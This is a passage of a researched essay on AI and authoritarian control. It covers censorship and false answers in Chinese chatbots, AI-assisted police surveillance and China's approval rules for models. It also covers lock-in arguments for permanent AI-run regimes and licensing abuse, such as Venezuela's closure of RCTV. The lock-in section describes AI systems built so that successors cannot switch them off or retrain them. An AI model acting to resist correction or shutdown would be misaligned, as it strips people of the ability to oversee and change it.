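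A government can influence foreign models in this way without any authority over them, and perhaps without trying. It has more direct power over companies at home. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, each in 100 separate conversations. Xu is the researcher who studied digital surveillance in Chinese counties.

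| Model | Origin | Refused to answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models | United States | 0 to 3% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

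Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data alone could explain the gap. If it did, the models should have refused much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. One early model is weak evidence about the effect of a law, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most likely explanation, because the rules require companies to keep certain political content out of their models.

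American models may also be cautious about criticising foreign rulers. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes research in which leading American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic leaders. The entry gives no refusal rates, so it is much weaker evidence than the two experiments.

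### A gate on models is a gate on information

People already ask language models about politics. Waight and colleagues found hundreds of questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party in a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Officials who decide whether a company may release a model can therefore influence what users learn from it, even if they set out to prevent hacking or weapons development.

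This influence is harder to notice than older forms of censorship. When Chinese censors deleted a post in 2013, the page showed that they had deleted it. A model trained to avoid a subject can produce a smooth answer that leaves out the important part. It can also produce a false one, and a user who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt an answer that he studied nuclear weapons. The students in Chen and Yang's study rarely looked for banned news, so the answers people get without searching matter a great deal. An uncensored chatbot could also mention a banned event while answering some other question, which gives a government that fears such news another reason to want control.

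The argument for tolerating criticism on social media does not apply to chatbots, because a government can learn about local officials from a citizen's angry post but learns nothing new from a model's criticism. It could learn more from users' questions, since people may ask a chatbot things they would never say in public. A government that obtained records of these questions as a condition of approving the chatbot would have some of the honest information that Wintrobe's dictator lacks, but only until users found out and became careful.

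A review limited to dangerous technical abilities need not affect political information. The risk to that information grows if the grounds for refusing a release are vague. King and colleagues found that Chinese websites were often unsure what they had to censor, and suggested that this uncertainty was a means of control because people censor themselves more when they don't know the limits. A developer waiting for permission to release an expensive model would have the same reason to remove any answer that might annoy the officials in charge.

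## AI surveillance and state approval of AI models in China

Chinese companies have needed official approval to offer a chatbot to the public since August 2023. Police forces across the country had by then spent about a decade buying facial recognition software. China is therefore the fullest working example of an authoritarian state that uses AI to control people and decides which AI they may have. It is more useful for studying what surveillance does for rulers who already face few limits, and how companies fare when they need permission. It offers little evidence about how a democracy might be lost, because the Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before it began either practice.

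### What officials do when they can find their opponents

Under the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, Chinese police first built databases of residents' photographs, addresses and identity numbers and linked them to scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) gives the example of a blacklisted petitioner who books a ticket to Beijing. The system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The project's second phase added street cameras.

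According to Xu, surveillance leads to more arrests and fewer public services because, once the police can identify the few likely organisers of a protest, arresting them is cheaper than providing services. Services keep moderate people from joining a protest, but they are expensive because everybody gets them.

The government introduced the system in some places years before others, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not have it yet. After the first phase, counties with a finished system spent 4 to 12 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method. Street cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13.

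Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. The total shortfall, which includes a small and statistically uncertain difference in education, was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so the need to fund security within a tight budget cannot fully explain it. These counties also had about 2 percent fewer hospital beds than they would have had without surveillance, though Xu found no clear effect on school enrolment.

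The spending figures end in 2007, two years after the first phase ended, and most of these systems used little or no AI. Human rights groups supplied the lists of prisoners and must have missed many. The gap in arrests had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either idea.

### Facial recognition and protests

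The best evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also examined 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

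Chinese police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after local unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So software has already replaced a few of the people who might refuse an order.

It was harder to determine whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the software appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used differences in weather. On a day when there are protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can keep people at home in one city while dry weather lets people gather in another. From 18 weather measurements and combinations of them, an algorithm selected the ones that best predicted unrest. The economists then tested whether the same protest-friendly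 weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI.

Police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest. Where police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI than average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. AI combined with new cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras without AI made no clear difference.

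Although the weather was random, the purchases were not. A police chief who buys facial recognition may also recruit informers, and the informers may be what stops the protests. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, so the result is unlikely to arise simply because well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests. Past unrest did not explain the result either. But no test of this kind can exclude everything else a determined police force might do. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four main versions it narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

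The reliance on news reports is another weakness, because police who get better at preventing protests may also get better at preventing news of them. The economists think this is unlikely because Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest. The economists' finding is about ordinary local protests, and they do not claim that AI is the main reason the regime is stable.

### What the police contracts did for the companies

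Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a Chinese facial-recognition company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops. The likely reasons are money and data, since a company can use what it learns from police video in other products. These gains are at odds with economists' usual expectation that dictatorships are bad at innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they build.

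Companies that won their first contracts from other government bodies in similar places gained less, again by about ten products. That difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant once Beraja and colleagues controlled for the size of the company and the contract. Most of the new products they counted were modest improvements, not breakthroughs. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether police demand drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

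Companies with police contracts were also more likely to start selling abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, tracks this trade across 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed closely by the United States with 215, but the two countries sold to quite different customers.

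| Average deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Weak democracies and autocracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but not more of China's other advanced technology. Strong democracies with unrest did not buy more surveillance AI. Elections and other institutions tended to get worse in the weak democracies and autocracies during the same years. The timing suggests that unrest creates the demand, but it does not show that the technology damaged the institutions, because a leader tightening control would probably buy surveillance AI and rig elections in the same year. The data come largely from company announcements and cover the number of deals, not their size.

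### False alarms and large crowds

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more skeptical of AI surveillance than earlier researchers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that no amount of computing power will let a government pick out unknown dissidents from a whole population, because real threats are too rare. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are dissidents, and judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. If the police make the software less sensitive to reduce false alarms, they will miss some of the ten.

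The arithmetic is right, but false alarms matter less to a dictator than to a democratic government. Narrowing a million people to 10,000 is useful if the police can check those 10,000 by other means, and the police risk little by giving an innocent person a warning visit where nobody can sue. False alarms make mass surveillance more expensive and less popular, but not useless. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at following people the police already suspect, and following suspects may be enough to stop an ordinary local protest.

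Surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the strict covid lockdowns, many of them holding blank sheets of paper. A grievance shared across the country can bring out people who appear in no police file. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, and also detained some protesters. Earlier that year, officials in Henan province had reportedly stopped customers of failing banks from travelling to a protest by turning the health codes on their phones red. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of the system, but the codes did what the officials wanted, so the episode is better evidence of how easily officials can turn a public health tool against protesters.

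Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they learn what they can get away with.

Language models are beginning to aid surveillance too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an operation that OpenAI uncovered in 2025, in which users who appeared to be in China used ChatGPT to help with code for a tool that monitors social media for protests. The tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama. Beraja and his co-authors measured whether facial recognition reduces unrest, but nobody has yet done the same for tools like this one.

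### How a company gets a chatbot approved

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the government, promotes terrorism or damages the country's image. Most countries have laws against promoting terrorism, but a ban on damaging the country's image could cover almost any criticism.

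In practice, a company cannot launch its service until the regulator accepts its filing, although the rules formally require only that it file. The process has five steps.

1. The company decides whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in China that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly every general chatbot.
2. It tests its own model and writes a safety assessment.
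3. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the regulator. It must also register its algorithm with the central office, a combination that the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
4. Officials question the model themselves and may send it back for changes. If they are satisfied, the national regulator adds the service to a public list.
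5. After the launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number. If the model produces illegal content, the company has to remove it, retrain the model and report the matter.

An app that merely connects to an approved model needs only a simpler registration with the local office. Earlier rules on AI-generated media also require providers to verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

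A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to have a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining national unity to discrimination and copyright infringement. Human reviewers must find at least 90 percent of a sample of answers acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second group includes questions about China's history, culture and political system, so a company cannot pass by blocking every mention of politics and has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

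### More than a thousand approvals and no list of refusals

The number of approved services has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the regulator's figures for the first two years, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the third. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest figure.

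| End of | Services on the national list |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Local offices had registered another 955 apps by the end of October 2026. These are counts of services, many of which are adapted versions of the same few models.

The regulator does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often they happen. The press has reported a few cases. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time, for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what they had done, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, months later. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that an application from Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba had stalled because of the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials were using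 a content review system as a bargaining tool in foreign policy.

Approval has since become faster, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they gave companies individual guidance and had cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This guidance also lets officials shape a model before the company formally applies, without having to record a refusal.

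In April 2026 the regulator and four other government bodies issued separate rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which took effect in July. In the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to a summary in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The newsletter also reports that the national planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

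### Has approval crippled Chinese AI?

China's record contradicts the strong claim, often made by opponents of licensing, that licensing must cripple innovation. In January 2025, well over a year after the rules took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time in mathematics and programming. As of late 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the leading American models. The public also uses generative AI widely. China had 602 million users in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026).

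The approval requirement may still have slowed Chinese companies down. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The remaining gap with American models could have several causes, because American limits on chip exports have held Chinese developers back at the same time and there is no China without the rules to compare against. Preparing thousands of test questions is also a bigger burden for a start-up than for Alibaba, although a start-up can avoid most of it by building on an approved model.

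Chinese approval does limited damage to innovation largely because it comes after training and concerns a narrow range of subjects. A company can teach a model to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre without making it worse at programming. Standard tests of ability contain few questions about Chinese politics, so they would not detect such omissions. Requiring government permission before training, or holding back models because they were too good at hacking, would restrict the abilities that developers compete on, so the Chinese experience is a poor guide to the effects of such rules.

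### Training, publishing and exporting models

The 2023 Measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Other activities come under different rules or none.

| What a Chinese developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model internally | No filing under the Measures |
| Offers a chatbot to the public in China | Acceptance by the national regulator |
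| Offers an app that connects to an approved model | Registration with the local office |
| Offers a service only to customers abroad | No filing under the Measures |
| Transfers a technology on the export control list | An export licence |

In 2020, shortly after President Trump demanded that TikTok's Chinese owner sell its American business, China added the kind of software TikTok uses to recommend videos to individual users to its long-standing list of export-controlled technologies. The government could then block a sale that included this software. It therefore has the legal means to keep AI technology in the country, but it has let developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download.

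Publishing a model's weights weakens the government's control over content. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. A programmer in Shanghai with suitable hardware could run such a version at home. The approval system does little to prevent this, but it determines what hundreds of millions of other people get when they open an ordinary app. Few of them are likely to look for anything else, judging by what Chen and Yang found about banned news sites.

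## Could an autocracy that controls advanced AI last indefinitely?

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, slightly longer than its Soviet counterpart did. Most authoritarian regimes end much sooner, but some writers fear that advanced AI could keep one in power for centuries or even permanently. Whether AI could do this depends on how such regimes usually end and which of those endings it would prevent.

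### How authoritarian regimes have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) traces the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group can supply its leaders, so a regime can outlive its leader. Regimes survived a dictator's loss of power about half the time. When a regime collapsed, another autocracy replaced it more often than a democracy did.

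The median regime lasted 14 years, but the types differed greatly.

| Who holds power | How long the regime lasts | Collapses that involved force |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Median of 8 years | More than 80% |
| The military as an institution | Median of 8 years; about 13% fail each year | Less than half |
| A dominant party | Longer than average | More than 60% |
| A royal family | Longer than average; about 2% fail each year | Most |

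Force here means a coup, uprising, insurgency or foreign invasion. The other regimes lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Nearly three-quarters of these unforced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of the forced ones. A reviewer in Al Majalla's *Paths to Power* objects that the three researchers overlook hybrid regimes, whose elections favour the government without fixing the result, and that their data stop in 2010.

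Even monarchies are far from permanent. If a regime runs the same risk of falling every year, its prospects are as follows.

| Yearly risk of falling | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |

Removing only some of the dangers would therefore not be enough for a regime to last indefinitely. Suppose coups, revolts and foreign enemies each have a 1 percent chance of ending the regime in any given year. If AI eliminated coups and revolts, the threat from foreign enemies would still leave the regime only an even chance of lasting 69 years.

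### The argument for permanent rule

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were short-lived by nature or by accident. Germany's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. According to Caplan, later leaders lose faith when they can compare their country with freer ones. A regime could shield its future leaders from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan called this the "totalitarian dilemma" in highlights from the chapter, published on Econlib (2005). There he saw great danger in technology that solves the succession problem and in movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

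Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could solve the succession problem more completely than anything Caplan discussed. Lock-in is a state in which a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change. Their argument has three premises.

1. An institution run by AI could preserve its founder's aims exactly. Computers can store many copies of a file and correct any errors by comparing them. The founder could also leave more than a written constitution, namely an AI system that judges new cases as he would have.
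2. AI could pursue those aims without human help. It could do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers, and the institution could replace any copy whose behaviour drifted.
3. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, nobody inside or outside it could stop it.

They conclude that it would be technically possible for such an institution to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they do not claim that this is likely. The first premise is the strongest, because computers already copy data almost perfectly. The second requires developers to give an AI exactly the aims its owner wants, which they cannot yet do reliably. The third assumes that the institution has already overcome its foreign rivals.

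### Coups and revolts

Machines that obey only the ruler would put an end to coups by soldiers. But somebody has to update and repair them. An officer planning a coup must win over many other officers, whereas an engineer who controls the updates might not have to persuade anyone. The ruler could divide control among several engineers so that none could change the system alone, but he would then have to stop them from uniting against him. He would face Svolik's problem of sharing power with allies, with engineers in place of generals. If AI did all the maintenance too, the ruler would depend entirely on having given it the right aims.

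Coups were becoming less common before AI could have had any effect. Military regimes fell from 38 percent of autocracies during the Cold War to less than 10 percent later, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. They also found that popular revolt was becoming a more common way for autocrats to lose power.

Surveillance can help the police arrest organisers early, though it works less well against a grievance that the whole country shares. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that if AI did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no force, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold. Revolt would then be almost impossible, but only in a country whose farms, power stations and army could run without people. A government that had automated only its offices would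 still be vulnerable to a general strike.

### Succession and negotiated change

Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime lasted through the following year in 87 percent of cases. They also wrote in Good Authority that coups occurred in 6 percent of the years when a dictator died in office, compared with 32 percent of the years when dictators left in other ways. Even regimes built around one person survive his death about 80 percent of the time, according to a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

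The more dangerous time may be before the leader dies. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and a dying leader cannot promise any. This may matter more now that dictators are older. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup calculates that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. A ruler who could trust an AI system to keep paying his allies after his death would have less to fear from them in his last years.

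These findings weaken the idea that succession brings regimes down, but Caplan was also concerned with whether a founder's aims survive. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 38 years after Stalin's death without his terror, and China's party stayed in power after Mao's death but brought back markets. The insiders who take over usually want to keep the regime because their own positions depend on it, but they may not want to keep the founder's policies. An AI system could enforce those policies only if the founder's successors could not switch it off or retrain it.

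Such a system would also prevent negotiated change, the kind of ending that most often leads to democracy. Rulers are more willing to negotiate if they expect to be safe afterwards. Geddes and colleagues found that 60 percent of leaders whose regimes gave way to democracy escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 27 percent of those whose regimes gave way to another autocracy. Personalist dictators fared worst, so they had the most reason to refuse a deal. AI would make refusal easier, because a ruler with obedient machines has less need to bargain. A ruler who wanted to step down could still do so, unless he had already given up the power to change the system.

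### Foreign rivals

Military defeat ended the rule of the Nazis, Mussolini, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A state with far better AI than its rivals could remove this threat to its rule as well. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how such a state might dominate other countries by force or threats, then monitor their technology and defeat any challenger. The state would need a much larger lead than any country has now, although a small lead could grow quickly if AI began to improve itself.

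A regime can also survive for several generations without any lead over its foreign rivals. North Korea has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer and freer South Korea, with help from China and later with nuclear weapons of its own.

However, if a government with rivals stopped improving its AI, it would soon be vulnerable to any country that kept improving its own. So it would have to keep adopting new weapons, industries and models. Each time it replaced its AI, it would have to pass the founder's aims on to a more capable system, which might be harder to inspect. The people in charge of the replacement could alter those aims or get them slightly wrong. A regime with no rivals could refuse all such changes, which is why the third premise of the lock-in argument matters so much.

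It is less clear how much comparisons with other countries weaken an autocracy. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, apparently because it entertained them. But Caplan's argument is mainly about future leaders, who learn about other countries to compete with them. Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms partly because the Soviet economy was falling behind the West.

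Competition could also weaken without a conquest. The few governments with advanced AI could agree to limit it and to leave each other's regimes alone. Such an agreement might prevent a war or a reckless race, but it would also ease the pressure on each government to change. A dictatorship could also become entrenched in one large country while the rest of the world stayed free, which 80,000 Hours considers separately from world domination.

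### Why a permanent system might fail

Rulers change their minds. Lenin's government banned most private trade, then allowed it again in 1921, when the economy was in ruins. A ruler who wants to be able to reverse his own policies must keep some way of changing the AI's aims, and his successors could use it after him. If he removes it, his earlier decisions will bind him as well as his successors.

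A system that nobody could change would have to deal with events its founder never imagined. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously, according to a review of his chapter in Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If every copy of an AI system had the same flaw, they could all fail at once. To handle unforeseen events, Finnveden and his co-authors want the system to apply the founder's judgement to new cases. But if it reached a surprising decision, someone would have to decide whether that was a fault or what the founder would have wanted, and whoever had that authority would hold much of the founder's power.

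Experts have also been wrong about whether tyrannies would last. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the history of the 20th century gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. These regimes still needed soldiers and workers, so their collapse is weak evidence about a regime that could replace both with AI, but it gives more reason to distrust confident predictions about how long any regime will last.

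### Weighing a small chance of permanence

Published estimates of the risk are rough guesses. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The 5 percent figure is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be a mistake to treat the estimate as a reason not to resist.

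Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate varies greatly depending on the conditions he assumes.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people remain free to decide about having children | 3% |
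| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork. He judges that government regulation of a powerful technology makes the outcome about three times as likely, and that losing all rival countries makes it 250 times as likely as keeping them.

A small chance of permanent dictatorship can still outweigh a larger chance of a temporary one. A 10 percent chance of a 30-year dictatorship amounts to 3 expected years of dictatorship (probability times duration), while a 0.3 percent chance of a 10,000-year dictatorship amounts to 30. The two would be equal if the longer dictatorship lasted 1,000 years. Nobody knows how long it would last, and a big enough guess would make even a tiny risk look more important than everything else. A sounder reason to give permanence extra weight is that people can recover from a temporary dictatorship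 and learn from it, as Spaniards did after Franco.

It is also uncertain how bad a permanent regime would be. 80,000 Hours notes that rulers repress people partly to protect their own position, so completely secure rulers would have less reason to do it. Caplan's history of totalitarian governments suggests otherwise. He argues that only a small part of their brutality was necessary to keep power, and that its main purpose was to change human nature.

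The risk of permanent harm is a reason both for and against government control of AI. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to a world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a greater threat. But some of those catastrophes, such as human extinction or an AI takeover, would also be irreversible. A national approval requirement for AI models is far easier to undo than a world government, as long as the officials who administer the requirement can still lose their power in an election.

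## How elected governments turn licensing power into political control

Voters can remove the officials who run a licensing system only if elections are fair. Some elected governments have gradually made elections less fair while continuing to hold them. Their early targets have often included broadcasters, which need a frequency from the state.

### Taking power by legal steps

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls this process executive aggrandisement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. A legislature, a referendum or an elected official approves each change, so the leader can present it as the voters' choice. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and later passed laws that made it easier to block websites and let the broadcasting regulator forbid coverage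 of certain subjects. In 2010 voters approved constitutional changes that allowed the president to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court.

A coup removes a leader illegally. In a self-coup, an elected leader stays in office but suspends the constitution in a single act, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Executive aggrandisement is slower and has become more common.

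Autocratic legalism is a closely related idea that puts more weight on method. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018) uses the term for leaders who combine an electoral mandate with legal change to dismantle the constitutional system they inherited. The main example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and 68 percent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. Such leaders rarely jail their opponents. Instead, an opponent may lose a job or be evicted over a small technical violation, and a critical newspaper may lose its advertisers. These harms can look like ordinary bad luck, and few courts recognise a right against them. The political scientist Javier Corrales, who used the term earlier for Venezuela, described the "use, abuse and non-use" of law, where non-use means ignoring a law that gets in the government's way.

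Every government makes rules that its opponents dislike. Bermeo notes that established democracies routinely change their communications laws, and that doing so is not in itself antidemocratic. A limit on how many stations one company may own could hurt a critic of the government and still be ordinary partisan policy, provided that it applies equally to the government's friends and the next parliament can repeal it. Scheppele's warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader. A single licensing decision rarely amounts to that, so the government's other actions matter too.

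### Why companies obey without an order

A licence becomes a means of political control under four conditions:

1. The regulator has discretion to grant, renew or refuse it.
2. It is worth far more to the holder than any one programme or product.
3. The reasons for refusal are vague or secret, so the holder cannot easily prove that politics decided the matter.
4. Holders comply in advance, without waiting for an order.

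Suppose a television company's licence is worth $500 million and its news programme, which criticises the government, is worth $10 million. If the owner thinks the programme adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing the licence, keeping the programme has an expected cost of 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million. This is more than the programme is worth, so he cancels it.

| Situation | Added risk | Value of licence | Expected cost | The programme |
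|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | Cancelled |
| The regulator must renew if the company passes fixed tests | 0% | $500 million | $0 | Stays |
| The company can reach most viewers without the licence | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Stays |
| The regulator must give reasons, and courts overturn four in five political refusals | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | Stays |

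Vague limits also lead owners to cancel more than they need to, as King and colleagues suggested of Chinese websites.

A government has less to lose when station owners comply in advance. If an owner resists, it must either tolerate the criticism or publicly close a popular station. Early compliance also leaves no license refusal to appeal and often no evidence that anyone made a threat.

Government contracts can also create this pressure. According to Bermeo, many Turkish media outlets belong to holding companies that depend on such contracts, and more than 80 journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone.

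### Venezuela closes its most popular channel

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV), on the air since 1953, was Venezuela's most watched channel in 2006, known for its soap operas and its hostile news coverage of President Hugo Chávez. A 1987 decree had given existing stations 20-year concessions and promised preference at renewal to those that obeyed the law. RCTV's concession ended on 27 May 2007. By then a telecommunications commission was responsible for concessions, and the president could appoint and dismiss its directors.

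The government had a serious complaint about how private channels covered the April 2002 coup, which removed Chávez for two days. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later recounted accusations that RCTV and others covered the opposition's marches and the swearing-in of the coup's leader at length but ignored the crowds demanding Chávez's return. A Venezuelan university's human rights centre reported that the main private channels had switched to films, soap operas and sport. Bermeo describes this kind of ambiguity, in which the institution under attack is not clearly democratic itself.

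But several channels had behaved this way, and the government treated them differently. Chávez began threatening concessions in 2002, comparing a hostile broadcaster to someone who poisons a public water pipe. In June 2006 his information minister said that some channels had since changed their programming and their "editorial line", while others had stubbornly kept behaving as they had in 2002. Venevisión, RCTV's main rival, had become much less critical in 2004. The government renewed Venevisión's concession, which expired on the same day as RCTV's.

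Officials also said RCTV had shown adult programmes when children were watching, and that the state had a duty to open the airwaves to more people. The Committee to Protect Journalists' investigation *Static in Venezuela* called the process arbitrary and opaque. RCTV said regulators had only ever warned it, while stations they had penalised kept their licences. In 2015 the Inter-American Court ruled that the real aim was to "silence critics of the government" and ordered Venezuela to restore the licence, according to Media Defence's *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement*. Venezuela's supreme court declared the ruling unenforceable.

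Chávez lost votes because of RCTV's closure. *Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) compares places where most people lost the channel with places where most had cable, which soon carried RCTV again. Chávez's support fell by about three to four percentage points among voters who lost the channel, apparently because they missed the programmes. In December 2007 voters narrowly rejected his plan to rewrite the constitution, his first defeat at the polls.

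He also gained better coverage on two other large channels. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts and found that Venevisión and Televen became more favourable to the government after RCTV left the air. Newspapers showed no similar change, so the researchers think the two channels shifted because they had lost a competitor, not because the closure had frightened all the media.

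This finding limits what the RCTV case can prove about compliance in advance. Better evidence comes from before the closure, when Venevisión softened its coverage as Chávez threatened broadcasters' concessions, and CPJ found that some outlets awaiting renewal had cut back on critical programmes. Caracas Chronicles' *Censorship without censors* (2010) argues that a vague, constant threat of closure led editors to silence their own organisations, so the government needed no censorship board. But criticism did not disappear at once. Human Rights Watch described public debate as still vibrant in 2008, and the opposition channel Globovisión stayed on the air in two large cities. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, found that support for Chávez fell after the closure in places that could receive Globovisión, relative to places that could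 not.

### Hungary takes a radio station off the air

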